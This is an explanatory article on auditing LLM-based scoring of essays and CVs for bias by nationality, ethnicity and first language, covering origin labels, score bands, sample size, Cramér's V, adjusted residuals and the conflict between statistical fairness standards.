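# Auditing LLM scoring systems for bias by nationality and origin: Cramér's V, stability over time, and correction

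## What an origin audit of an LLM scoring system tries to find out

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue a given text. The continuation can be a number, so universities and employers have begun to use LLMs to mark admissions essays, CVs and statements of purpose. An LLM scoring system consists of the model, its prompt (the instructions that accompany each piece of work) and its scoring guide. It gives each person or piece of work a number, a grade or a category. An origin audit tests whether those scores vary with where people come from. "Origin" covers nationality, country, ethnicity and first language, and people who share one of these may differ in another. A Swiss national may have grown up speaking Italian, and a Singaporean may be Chinese, Malay or Indian by ethnicity, so an auditor has to say which kind of origin the audit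 measured.

### From application to decision

Purdue University's summer research programme for undergraduates is a useful example because *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) includes the programme's whole prompt and scoring guide. About 3,000 students applied for summer 2026. Fixed rules, such as a minimum grade average and a statement of at least 450 words, cut the pool to about 1,200. A script then sent each statement to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a short instruction, the scoring guide and a few statements the programme coordinator had already scored. The guide has six parts, each worth 0 to 3 points. On "initiative", for instance, a student who mentions only coursework gets 0, and one who sought out opportunities beyond the home institution gets 3.

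An invented applicant won a place at a summer school abroad, wants a doctorate in materials science and names nobody at Purdue. The model might give this applicant 2 for motivation, 3 for initiative, 1 for understanding of the programme, 3 for career direction, 2 for reflection and 1 for problem solving, a total of 12 out of 18. For each mark, it gives reasons for and against and quotes the statement. All of this goes into one row of a spreadsheet. The coordinator went through the rows in order of total score, checked the quoted evidence and flagged the strong candidates.

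The model ran overnight for 4.6 hours and cost $25. It rejected nobody, but the coordinator reviewed 1,200 people in about four hours, an average of twelve seconds each, so the score probably influenced much of where the coordinator focused. Aggarwal and colleagues call the human review essential and leave a fairness audit across groups of applicants to future work.

Virginia Tech uses a model more cautiously. According to its *FAQs* (2025), one person and one AI reader score each application essay on a 12-point scale, a second person steps in if the scores differ by more than two points, and people make every admission decision. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that the tool can process about 250,000 essays in under an hour. Origin could still matter, because if the model marked one group a point too low, it would change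 which applicants get a second human reader.

For Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, investigators sent identical CVs to identical job listings on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores, and on Talenteria, which advertises ChatGPT for initial screening, the differences were large enough to separate an interview from a rejection. Grant funding seems to be at an earlier stage of using LLM scores than hiring. In a research trial, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found only weak agreement between model scores and human panels. The models did almost as well with just the title and abstract as with the full proposal, so the paper calls the scores "pattern-based guesses". If a score rests on such patterns, an origin audit tries to find out whether any of them track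 origin.

### How origin reaches the model

Sometimes the file explicitly includes the person's origin. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (both long superseded) pairs of invented immigration cases, each with country of origin as one of its nine lines.

A name or an address can also suggest a writer's origin to a model, and telling the model to ignore it may not help. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which of four first languages an essay's writer had, using only the language of the essay. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 96.5 out of 100 on F1, a standard accuracy measure. When the researchers added a signature with a name and address from the wrong country, the score fell to 24.6, although the prompt told the model to disregard such hints. Blanking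 out names and places brought it back to 95.6. Blanking did not remove misleading cultural remarks, such as one about drinking espresso standing at the bar, and with remarks like these in the essays the score stayed at 28.3.

A school or employer is a subtler clue to origin. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of LLMs as peer reviewers, found a penalty for low-prestige institutions more consistently than any broad demographic effect. Because a university's name usually indicates its country, such a penalty could fall on whole countries without any model responding to nationality itself.

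LLMs can infer a candidate's ethnicity from a résumé even when the name is removed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models tested recovered ethnicity with F1 between 92.5 and 99.7. Languages looked like the main clue, because Gemini 3 Flash's F1 fell to 13.0 once the researchers deleted them. But they deleted languages last, so the study didn't show how well models could infer ethnicity from the other clues alone. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) addressed this by giving all 620 of its résumés the same language line, "English (Professional proficiency)". Models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average, from sentences about community work and interests. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%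 depending on the model.

The writing itself is the hardest route to close. In *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) masked names, places and nationalities in essays by learners of English. They put a sentence before each essay stating the writer's first language, tried nine languages in turn, and picked the one for which Llama 3.1 70B gave the essay the highest probability. The pick was correct for 96% of 900 test essays, compared with 11% by chance. The model may have been trained on those essays, but accuracy was still 92% on a second collection that was not public when the model was released.

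A model that can detect origin does not necessarily score by it, so an auditor has to measure the scores themselves. The models that identified ethnic background in Chen and Xiao's study gave minority and Anglo versions of a résumé suitability scores within 0.13 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Tan and colleagues, however, found systematic differences in outcome that favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men.

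### Four questions that people run together

*Do scores differ by origin?* Answering this requires only each person's score and origin. If applicants from abroad average 11 out of 18 and domestic applicants average 12, the scores differ, but the averages don't explain why.

*Does origin itself change the score?* This is a causal question, and the natural way to answer it is an identity swap, which means scoring the same work again with only the stated or implied origin changed. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, cautions that a difference between two versions may not be an effect of identity, because results can also shift with the wording of the template, the number of tokens in a name and edits with no demographic content. Identical requests can also return different answers. The résumé versions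 in this study also included a clause about affiliations and, for some groups, an extra language, so the paper does not attribute differences between groups to race separately from the content of that clause.

A gap in average scores and a causal effect of origin can each occur without the other. Suppose trained graders would score applicants from abroad one point higher on average than domestic applicants, but the model takes a point off for foreign origin. The averages match even though the model has marked down every applicant from abroad. Or suppose the model ignores origin, but one group had fewer chances to do research and so has less to write about. That group's average is then lower even though origin has no effect on how the model scores.

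To decide whether a difference in scores is unjustified, the auditor needs a view of what the score should measure. From here on, "bias" means a difference in scores by origin that the quality being assessed does not explain. For example, Purdue gives its top mark for initiative to students who looked beyond their own institution, which is easier in some countries than in others. Whether the resulting gap is fair depends on whether the programme wants to reward achievement or drive, and more data won't settle that choice.

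Even when origin clearly changes the result, people may disagree about whether it should. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to pick the person from the Global South, mostly when that person's country was poor. The other two, both small open models, leaned towards the person from the Global North regardless of the country's income. The models chose by country in both cases, but a reader who thinks scarce help should go where the need is greatest will object only to the preference for the Global North.

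Whether a difference in scores by origin is unlawful depends on the place, the kind of decision and the legal test, so it can't be determined from a statistic alone. In the United States, the law generally prohibits discrimination by national origin in employment, housing, lending and education, according to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment (treating someone differently because of the trait) from disparate impact (a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group more than others).

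### Three statistical standards of fairness

Most statistical definitions of "the groups fare equally" belong to one of three families. G is a person's origin group, S is the model's score, and Y is the truth that the score should track. In practice, Y comes from a reference score, usually given by trained human graders, and that score may itself be flawed. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

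- Independence, S ⊥ G: every group gets the same distribution of scores. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) discusses the best-known version, equal selection rates, under the name in its title.
- Separation, S ⊥ G | Y: among people of equal true quality, every group gets the same distribution of scores. With two outcomes this means equal error rates.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ G | S: a given score means the same thing in every group. Of the people who score high, the same fraction deserve it.

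Each sounds like something a fair system should satisfy. To see the trouble, imagine two groups of 200 applicants. Trained graders consider 100 people in group A strong, and 60 in group B. The model calls each applicant high or low. Here are three ways it could do so, with the figure for A before the figure for B:

| Standard that holds | Scored high | Strong applicants scored high | Weak applicants scored high | Strong among the high scorers | Strong among the low scorers |
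|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 50%, 38% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 63% | 20%, 10% |
| Sufficiency | 50%, 25% | 90%, 75% | 10%, 4% | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% |
| Independence | 50%, 50% | 80%, 100% | 20%, 29% | 80%, 60% | 20%, 0% |

The independence row adds 24 promotions in group B to those in the separation row. Only 12 strong applicants in B had not already been promoted, so at least 12 of the added promotions must go to weak applicants. As a result, both the error rates and the meaning of a high score differ between the groups.

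Better tuning can't remove this conflict. Let p be the share of strong applicants in a group, t the chance that a strong applicant scores high and f the chance that a weak one does. The group's overall share of high scores is then pt + (1 − p)f. Separation requires t and f to be the same in both groups, so their shares of high scores differ by (p_A − p_B)(t − f). In the example this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the gap between 50% and 38%. The gap disappears only if the groups have equal shares of strong applicants or if t = f, which would make the score useless. Independence and sufficiency also conflict. If the same share of each group scores high, and high and low scores mean the same in both, the groups must have equal shares of strong applicants, which they don't in the example.

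*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves in general that when the groups' true rates differ, no informative score can satisfy any two of the standards, except that a perfect score satisfies both separation and sufficiency. Weaker versions of the standards can be compatible. For example, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that independence is compatible with equal treatment of only the strong applicants.

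Separation and sufficiency came into conflict in the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts for American judges whether a defendant will reoffend, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, which violates separation. The developer, Northpointe, answered that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups, which satisfies sufficiency. Both claims could be true, but because reoffending rates differed between the groups and prediction was imperfect, the scores could not meet both criteria.

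A plain test of origin against score, the kind usually summarised by Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1), checks only independence. The auditor counts how many people from each group fall into each score band, without using the true outcome, Y. The test would therefore flag the separation row of the table, where a strong applicant has the same 80% chance in either group, and pass the independence row, where a strong applicant from A does worse than one from B. This limitation comes from what is counted. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) applies Cramér's V to origin against pairs of predicted and true outcomes, which takes error rates into account but requires reliable true outcomes.

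The auditor first labels origin, sorts the scores into bands, and checks that each group is large enough. The auditor then builds a table of counts, calculates Cramér's V, and looks for patterns that a single number may hide. Comparison with reference scores helps distinguish bias from real differences, and identity swaps test whether origin itself changes the score. Finally, the auditor varies the test format and repeats the measurements over time before considering whether and how to correct a gap.

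## Preparing the data: origin labels, score bands and sample size

The auditor decides which origin group each person belongs to, where each score band begins and how many people the sample needs. Any of these decisions can hide a score gap between groups or make one appear.

### Nationality, ethnicity and first language

The origin label has to match the bias the auditor suspects. If the auditor suspects that the model gives lower scores to second-language phrasing, the table needs first languages. If the auditor suspects that a passport country printed on the form affects the score, it needs nationalities. Different origin labels can pick out different people. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 16.8% of residents had been born abroad, according to *International migration, England and Wales* (2022) from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), and 18.3% identified with an ethnic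 group other than White, according to the ONS's *Ethnic group, England and Wales* (2022). These groups are similar in size but don't contain all the same people. For example, someone born in Warsaw may be only in the first, and a Londoner of Bangladeshi descent only in the second. Birth abroad is also a poor guide to weak English, since 87% of those who arrived in the decade before the census told the ONS that they spoke English well, very well or as their main language.

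Suppose a model passes 40% of people whose first language is English and 20% of everyone else, regardless of nationality. If 90% of domestic applicants and 30% of foreign ones grew up with English, the pass rates by nationality are 38% and 26%. An auditor who 

compares only these rates would attribute a 12-point gap to nationality and miss the 20-point gap by first language.

### Where the labels come from

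Applicants are usually the best source on their own ethnicity and first language, but they are less reliable on legal status. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Understanding the Quality of Alternative Citizenship Data Sources for the 2020 Census*, compared survey answers about citizenship with administrative records. The two disagreed about individuals more often than earlier comparisons of totals had suggested, and the surveys showed a significantly lower share of noncitizens. Some applicants also leave the question blank, and they may not resemble those who answer.

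Passport and enrolment records are better for legal nationality, but they follow the record-keeper's rules. ONS's *Country of birth (extended) and passports held* counts people with several passports once, under their UK passport if they have one, so someone with British and Nigerian passports appears as British. Administrative records of ethnicity can be much less accurate. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* reports that Florida hospitals recorded 92% of Black mothers correctly but only 28% of American Indian and Alaska Native mothers, and recorded 30% of the latter as Asian or Pacific Islander.

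Auditors who have neither source often guess origin from names. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared such guesses with the self-descriptions of 19,924 people who had written social science articles. The best tool for race and ethnicity was wrong for 14% of them, even with partly correct guesses counted as correct. For Black, Middle Eastern or North African, and Filipino scholars, it was wrong between 55% and 80% of the time. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) reports a similar overall error rate, 15.1%, for guesses based on the surnames and addresses of North Carolina voters. That method failed to identify 29.1% of Black voters and 7.5% of white voters. Married surnames also cause errors. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026)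 finds surname guesses less accurate for Asian and Hispanic women than for men of the same groups. Replacing the married surname improved the guesses for women whose partner was of another race, often by a lot.

Nationality is harder to guess than these broad American categories. In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 the names of academics and asked it to choose among 99 countries. It picked the country of the person's institution, which may not be their nationality, 58.6% of the time. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) reports 77.6% accuracy for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, also with 99 nationalities, but the names came from Wikipedia, so the model may sometimes have recognised the person.

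A name can reveal a person's ethnicity without revealing their nationality. Most of the LLMs tested in *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models* (2024) correctly identified the nationality of people with Hispanic names half the time or less, because migration has spread the same names across many countries.

Names are the right source of origin labels, though, when the LLM sees them and the auditor wants to know whether foreign-looking names score lower. Such an audit needs to measure how others are likely to classify a person, and Lockhart and colleagues point out that a guess from a name measures this, not the person's identity or legal status. This reason for using names doesn't apply if someone removed them before scoring.

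### What wrong labels do to the gap

If two groups of equal size, A and B, pass at 40% and 20%, and 15% of each group is mislabelled as the other, then the people labelled A are 85% A and 15% B. Their pass rate is 0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 20% = 37%, and the same calculation for B gives 23%. The label errors reduce the measured gap from 20 points to 14, and Cramér's V from about 0.22 to 0.15, although the model's scores are unchanged.

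Labeling errors shrink the measured gap more when one group is much smaller than the other. If 900 domestic applicants pass at 40% and 100 foreign applicants pass at 20%, the true gap is 20 points. When 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, the group labeled foreign contains 135 domestic applicants and only 85 foreign ones, and the measured gap falls to about 7 points.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured this shrinkage using North Carolina voter records. Voters there state their own race when they register, so the researchers knew the true gap in their sample: the share of registered Democrats was 52.9 points higher among Black voters than among white voters. When they instead used each tool's best guess of race as the label, the estimated gap was 36% to 65% too small across the tools, which included three LLMs.

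This arithmetic assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the scores. If they are related, the errors can also widen a gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the LLMs in that study, left half of the voters unlabelled, and the Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" were older than Black voters in general. Among the voters it labelled, white voters appeared about 10.3 years older than Black voters on average, when the true difference was 4.3 years. Essay scores could be distorted in a similar way. Lockhart and colleagues found that the tool recognised Black scholars more often if a parent had a PhD than if neither parent had gone to college, while the reverse was true for Indian scholars. If children of graduates write higher-scoring essays, the mislabelled people's scores would not be representative of their group.

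An auditor should therefore not quietly drop people without an origin label. Their scores are on file, so the auditor can at least check whether they score differently from everyone else. The auditor can also ask a sample of applicants for their origin and compare the answers with the labels to calculate the error rate. In the simple example above, an auditor who knows that 15% of labels are wrong can divide the 14-point gap by 0.7 (1 − 2 × 0.15) to recover the true gap of 20 points.

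A more sophisticated correction, BIRDiE, works from the probability of each race rather than a single best guess, and uses the outcome to refine those probabilities. In tests by Pipal and colleagues, its best version estimated the registration gap at 54.1 points, very close to the truth. But BIRDiE assumes that, once race and place of residence are fixed, the outcome does not depend on the name. That is reasonable for party registration, but an LLM that gives lower scores to foreign-looking names would violate it, so the method could fail in the very case an origin audit is meant to detect.

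### Merging countries into regions

Few applicant pools contain enough people from every country, so auditors merge countries into larger groups. This raises the count in each group and usually makes guesses from names more accurate. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 75.3% when Ming and colleagues merged their 99 countries into 39 groups, and to 79.1% with 12 groups. In Inoshita's study, GPT-4.1-mini was slightly less accurate when choosing among 14 regions (75.1%) than among nationalities (77.6%), and improved only with six continent-sized groups. One possible reason is that regions have no agreed borders. Egypt, for instance, could go under Africa or the Middle East. Broad groups still leave many errors. With seven groups, *Large-scale diversity estimation through surname origin inference* (2018) reports correct guesses for 61% of African surnames and 84% of Slavic ones.

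Grouping countries by region can hide differences between them. If a model passes 20% of applicants from one country and 40% from its neighbour, a region with equal numbers from both has a pass rate of 30%. Comparing it with another region at 30% shows no difference. The same problem appears in the name-guessing results, where the best tool in the study by Lockhart and colleagues was wrong for fewer than 10% of Asian scholars overall but more than half of Filipino scholars.

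Countries can also be merged by national income, which would bring out a preference like the one AlDahoul and colleagues found for people from poor countries. Merging by continent could blur such a preference, because continents mix rich and poor countries. An auditor who suspects that phrasing affects the scores can merge first languages by family. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) used Cramér's V to audit the fictional people that LLMs invent. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, they had GPT-5 sort the models' many free-text descriptions into a minimal set of categories, and then had humans check the result. The auditor should publish what was put in each group and keep the original country in the data, so that others can try a different grouping.

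### Where to cut the scores

Cramér's V works on categories, so the auditor has to cut a score like Purdue's 18-point total into bands. Here are invented scores for 100 domestic applicants and 100 from abroad:

| Score | Domestic | From abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 20 | 20 |
| 9–11 | 30 | 45 |
| 12–14 | 30 | 15 |
| 15–18 | 20 | 20 |

If scores of 0–8 are grouped as low, 9–14 as medium and 15–18 as high, the domestic applicants and those from abroad each have 20, 60 and 20 people in the three bands, and Cramér's V is 0. With a single cut at 12, 50% of domestic applicants but only 35% of those from abroad are in the upper band, and V is about 0.15. Keeping all four bands gives a V of 0.20.

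If the programme interviews everyone who scores 12 or more, applicants from abroad are 15 percentage points less likely to get an interview, but the three-band audit would show no gap. The real decision threshold should therefore always be one of the cut points. Other cuts can also be useful, but a difference between 3 and 6 matters little if everyone below 12 is rejected.

The real threshold is sometimes not obvious. Purdue's coordinator had no pass mark and read the applications in order of score, so a sensible cut would be the score below which applications rarely got a close look. Virginia Tech brings in a second reader when the human and AI scores differ by enough, so an auditor should band that difference as well as the AI's score. Dividing the applicants into equal fifths by score keeps every band well filled, but the cut points then depend on who applied, and next year's top fifth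 may start at a different score.

### How many people are enough

Pearson's chi-squared test is the usual way to check whether chance could explain the pattern in a table. It compares the count in each cell with the count expected if origin and score were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of people. The test's p-value (the probability of a pattern at least this strong if only chance were at work) is an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are small. The statistician William Cochran's rule of thumb from the 1950s, which Gursoy and Kakadiaris also recommend for audits of automated decisions, is that the expected count should be at least five in 80% of the cells and at least one in all of them.

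Cochran never explained how he chose the numbers in his rule, but they work well. Kroonenberg and Verbeek (2018), in *The Tale of Cochran's Rule*, checked 1.3 million possible tables that satisfy it. For a test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was between 4% and 6% for most table sizes, and between 3% and 7% for nearly all 2×3 tables. The rule was never meant for 2×2 tables, for which they recommend an exact test.

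Forty nationalities and five bands make 200 cells, so the rule allows at most 40 of them to have an expected count below five. If each band holds a fifth of the applicants, a nationality needs 25 people to have an expected count of five in every cell. With 1,200 applicants, the average is six per cell, but applicants are rarely spread evenly across countries. If ten nationalities account for 900 of them and the other thirty have ten people each, the expected count in each cell of those thirty rows is 10 × 240 / 1,200 = 2. That puts 150 cells below five, or 75% of the table, when the limit is 20%. If the top band holds only 5% of applicants, the expected count there for a nationality of ten is 0.5, which also breaks the rule's requirement that no expected count be below one.

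The auditor can merge countries or bands, or use an exact test. An exact test goes through every table with the same row and column totals as the real one and adds up the probabilities of those at least as extreme. When there are too many tables, software draws a random sample of them instead. The p-value can differ a lot from the ordinary test's. For an example with 12 patients, Kroonenberg and Verbeek get 0.0498 from the ordinary test and 0.12 from the exact one. They also note that in a table this small, one misclassified case can change the conclusion. No test can make up for having too few applicants, though. With ten applicants from a country, the difference between a 20% and a 40% pass rate is two people.

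A table can satisfy Cochran's rule and still be too small to reveal a gap that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between pass rates of 40% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 80 people in each group. If 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, the expected measured rates become 37% and 23%, and the required sample roughly doubles to about 165 per group.

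### Deciding before looking

Three sources of labels, three ways to merge countries and four sets of bands give 36 possible audits of the same scores. If each audit had a 5% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%. The audits overlap, so the real chance is lower, but an auditor who tries them all and reports the most striking result still has a good chance of finding "bias" in a fair system. A company that wants a clean result can instead report the audit with the lowest V, which in the example above is the one with three bands, where V = 0. Gursoy and Kakadiaris warn of the same "cherry-picking" among fairness metrics; one IBM toolkit contained more than 70 of them in 2022.

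Before anyone sees scores broken down by origin, the auditor should write a dated plan that specifies the kind of origin and its source, the treatment of unlabelled people, the groups, the cut points, the test and the significance level. Expected counts depend only on the row and column totals, so the auditor can check Cochran's rule, merge groups that are too small and adjust the bands without learning how any group scored. The auditor can still investigate anything unforeseen that turns up later, but should report it as a lead to test on new data.

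The plan should also cover how the auditor will identify which cells caused a significant result. Forty nationalities and five score bands give 200 cells, and testing each at the 5% level would flag about ten by chance alone. Gursoy and Kakadiaris suggest either a stricter level such as 0.001 or a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of cells. Here the correction gives 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025 per cell, which only a very large gap could reach in a group of ten or twenty people.

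## Calculating Cramér's V and judging its size

Once everyone has an origin group and a score band, the auditor puts the counts in a contingency table, with groups in the rows and bands in the columns. Cramér's V summarizes the table as one number. It is 0 when every group has the same mix of bands, and 1 when the association is complete, for example when all members of each group fall in a band that contains no other group. Harald Cramér published it in 1946 in *Mathematical Methods of Statistics* as a rescaled version of Karl Pearson's chi-squared statistic.

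### A table of human grades

*TOEFL11* (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2013) describes a collection of 12,100 essays, which is a good size for a worked example. The writers were taking the TOEFL, a test of academic English for people who want to study abroad, in 2006 and 2007. The researchers drew 1,100 essays for each of eleven first languages, spread as evenly as they could over eight topics. Trained human raters graded every essay from 1 to 5. If two raters differed by more than a point, a third read the essay. The researchers then sorted the combined grades into three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5).

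| First language | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 15 | 412 | 673 |
| Hindi | 29 | 429 | 642 |
| French | 63 | 577 | 460 |
| Spanish | 79 | 563 | 458 |
| Turkish | 90 | 616 | 394 |
| Telugu | 94 | 659 | 347 |
| Italian | 164 | 623 | 313 |
| Chinese | 98 | 727 | 275 |
| Korean | 169 | 678 | 253 |
| Arabic | 296 | 605 | 199 |
| Japanese | 233 | 679 | 188 |
| Total | 1,330 | 6,568 | 4,202 |

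The first step is to calculate the counts expected if first language and band were unrelated. For Arabic essays in the low band, the row and column totals give 1,100 × 1,330 / 12,100 = 120.9. Every language has 1,100 essays, so the expected counts are the same in every row: 120.9 low, 597.1 medium and 382.0 high.

Chi-squared (χ²) adds up how far the observed counts (O) are from the expected ones (E) over all 33 cells:

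χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Squaring keeps surpluses and shortfalls from cancelling out. Dividing by E makes a surplus of 20 essays count for more in a cell where 100 are expected than in one where 600 are. The Arabic low cell contributes (296 − 120.9)² / 120.9, or about 254, while the Turkish high cell, with 394 essays against an expected 382, contributes 0.4. The contributions from all cells add up to 1,487.

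To judge whether chance could produce a total that large, the auditor needs the table's degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can be filled in freely before the row and column totals determine the rest. Here that is (11 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 20. If first language and band were unrelated, χ² would average about 20 and would exceed 31.4 in only one sample in twenty. A total of 1,487 practically rules out chance.

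Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, recommend that lenders use formal tests of this kind instead of ad hoc rules for deciding when two groups' outcomes are similar enough. They argue that a test allows for sampling error and lets the lender set the false alarm rate in advance.

The test doesn't measure how big the differences are, though, because χ² grows with the number of essays. A tenth as many essays with the same percentages in every row would give a χ² of 149, with exactly the same gaps between languages. Cramér's V removes this dependence by dividing by n, the number of essays, and then by the largest value that χ²/n can take in a table with r rows and c columns:

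V = √( χ² / (n × (min(r, c) − 1)) )

The smaller side of this table has three categories, so V = √(1,487 / (12,100 × 2)) = 0.248. A V of 1 would require each language to fall entirely within a single band, which can't quite happen here because the band totals aren't multiples of 1,100, the total for each language. *On the maximum of Cramer's V* (2025) argues for modifying the formula so that its maximum is 1.

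No language model was used to assign these grades. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the differences to who was in the sample. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), which later had a model score the same essays, also attributes them to real differences in proficiency between the groups. The raters may also have graded some kinds of English more harshly than others, but the table is not enough to tell whether they did.

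A model that reproduced the human grades perfectly would have the same V as those grades, 0.25. A model with a V of 0 that placed the same overall share of essays in each band as the raters did would have to disagree with them about at least 1,500 essays. V alone therefore cannot show whether a model is biased.

### Which cells drive the result

V gives no hint of which languages differ or in which direction. For that, the auditor calculates an adjusted residual for each cell, which is the gap between the observed and expected counts divided by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

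R = (O − E) / √( E × (1 − row share) × (1 − column share) )

The row share is the fraction of all essays that are in that row, here 1/11, and the column share works the same way. For Arabic in the low band, R = 175.1 / √(120.9 × 0.909 × 0.890) = 17.7. If first language and band were unrelated, about 95% of residuals would lie between −1.96 and 1.96. The full set looks like this:

| First language | Low | Medium | High |
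|---|---|---|---|
| German | −10.7 | −11.7 | +19.3 |
| Hindi | −9.3 | −10.7 | +17.3 |
| French | −5.9 | −1.3 | +5.2 |
| Spanish | −4.2 | −2.2 | +5.0 |
| Turkish | −3.1 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Telugu | −2.7 | +3.9 | −2.3 |
| Italian | +4.4 | +1.6 | −4.6 |
| Chinese | −2.3 | +8.2 | −7.1 |
| Korean | +4.9 | +5.1 | −8.6 |
| Arabic | +17.7 | +0.5 | −12.2 |
| Japanese | +11.3 | +5.2 | −12.9 |

At the 0.001 level that Gursoy and Kakadiaris suggest, a cell is significant when its residual is above 3.29 or below −3.29. Here 23 of the 33 cells are significant, and Turkish is the only language with no significant cells. The Bonferroni correction gives the same 23.

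The German, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese rows together account for 82% of χ². Without those four languages, V for the other seven would be 0.13, so V depends on which groups are compared as well as on the scoring system.

Like χ², residuals depend on sample size. With a tenth of the essays, the residual for the Arabic low cell would be 5.6 instead of 17.7, even with the same 27% of Arabic speakers in the low band. A large residual means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the auditor needs a different measure for the size of the difference.

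One option is the ratio of observed to expected counts, often called lift. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) used it in *StereoTales* to find stereotypes in about 650,000 stories by 23 language models. They fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion, and tested which other traits the models tended to add. They counted a pairing only if it was statistically significant and at least twice as common as expected. In the TOEFL11 table, only Arabic in the low band meets that standard, with a lift of 2.4. German in the high band has the largest residual but a lift of only 1.8. Because 35% of all essays are in the high band, a lift of 2 would have required 69% of German speakers to be there. A large surplus can easily fall short of doubling in a band that holds a third or more of the essays.

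### Where "small", "medium" and "large" come from

Audits often put a label on V. The labels usually go back to the American psychologist Jacob Cohen, who proposed them for a related quantity, w = √(χ²/n). He called 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. V is w divided by √(min(r, c) − 1), so the cut-offs for V shrink as the smaller side of the table grows:

| Categories on the smaller side | Small | Medium | Large |
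|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

With three bands, the TOEFL11 figure of 0.25 counts as medium. An auditor who mistakenly used the first row's cut-offs would call it small.

Even with the right row of cut-offs, the label depends on how the auditor groups the scores. Suppose a university cares only about who reaches the high band, and the auditor merges low and medium. The table now has two columns, and V rises to 0.299, just short of the two-category cut-off of 0.30. The label therefore drops from medium to small, even though the essays and their grades haven't changed.

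The abstract of *A power primer*, Cohen's short guide to his methods, calls his values "conventional", and other researchers have chosen different ones. *GEMCo* (2026), which compares two collections of counselling data, divides Cohen's values by the square root of one less than the number of categories, even though the smaller side of its table has only two. It describes this choice as deliberately stricter. With nine categories, its cut-offs are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.18, so a V of 0.20 between two groups would be large by that convention and small by Cohen's.

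Cao and colleagues rescale V against cut-offs that depend on the table's size. This makes tables of different shapes easier to compare, but the rescaled value then depends on the convention used to set the cut-offs.

A bigger problem for an audit is that the labels are unrelated to what the scores are used to decide. The earlier gap between pass rates of 40% and 20%, for example, has a V of 0.22, which is small by Cohen's standard, although people in one group are half as likely to pass. Le Jeune and colleagues discarded every table below the medium cut-off. That is reasonable for researchers searching many pairs of traits for the strongest patterns, but an auditor who applied the same filter to one hiring system would miss this gap.

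*Rules of thumb on magnitudes of effect sizes*, a statistics page from the MRC CBU research unit in Cambridge, passes on a recommendation to judge effects in context where possible and avoid "canned" values like Cohen's. The auditor can report V with the percentages behind it. In TOEFL11, for example, 61% of German speakers and 17% of Japanese speakers reached the high band, and readers can understand that difference without a label such as "small" or "large". Any threshold the audit needs belongs in the plan that the auditor writes before seeing the results.

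### How much V chance alone produces

If an auditor has 300 essays instead of 12,100, in the same eleven languages and three bands, V will be above 0 even if first language has no connection with the grades. Random variation leaves some cells a little too full and others a little too empty. Because χ² squares these differences, each one raises χ² and therefore V.

When the two variables in an 11 × 3 table are unrelated, χ² averages about 20, the table's degrees of freedom, whatever the sample size. With 300 essays, this gives a V of √(20 / (300 × 2)) = 0.18, and one such sample in twenty would reach 0.23, which is labelled a medium effect. With all 12,100 essays, the typical chance value is only 0.03. A table of this shape needs about 2,000 essays before the typical chance value drops to the cut-off for a small effect.

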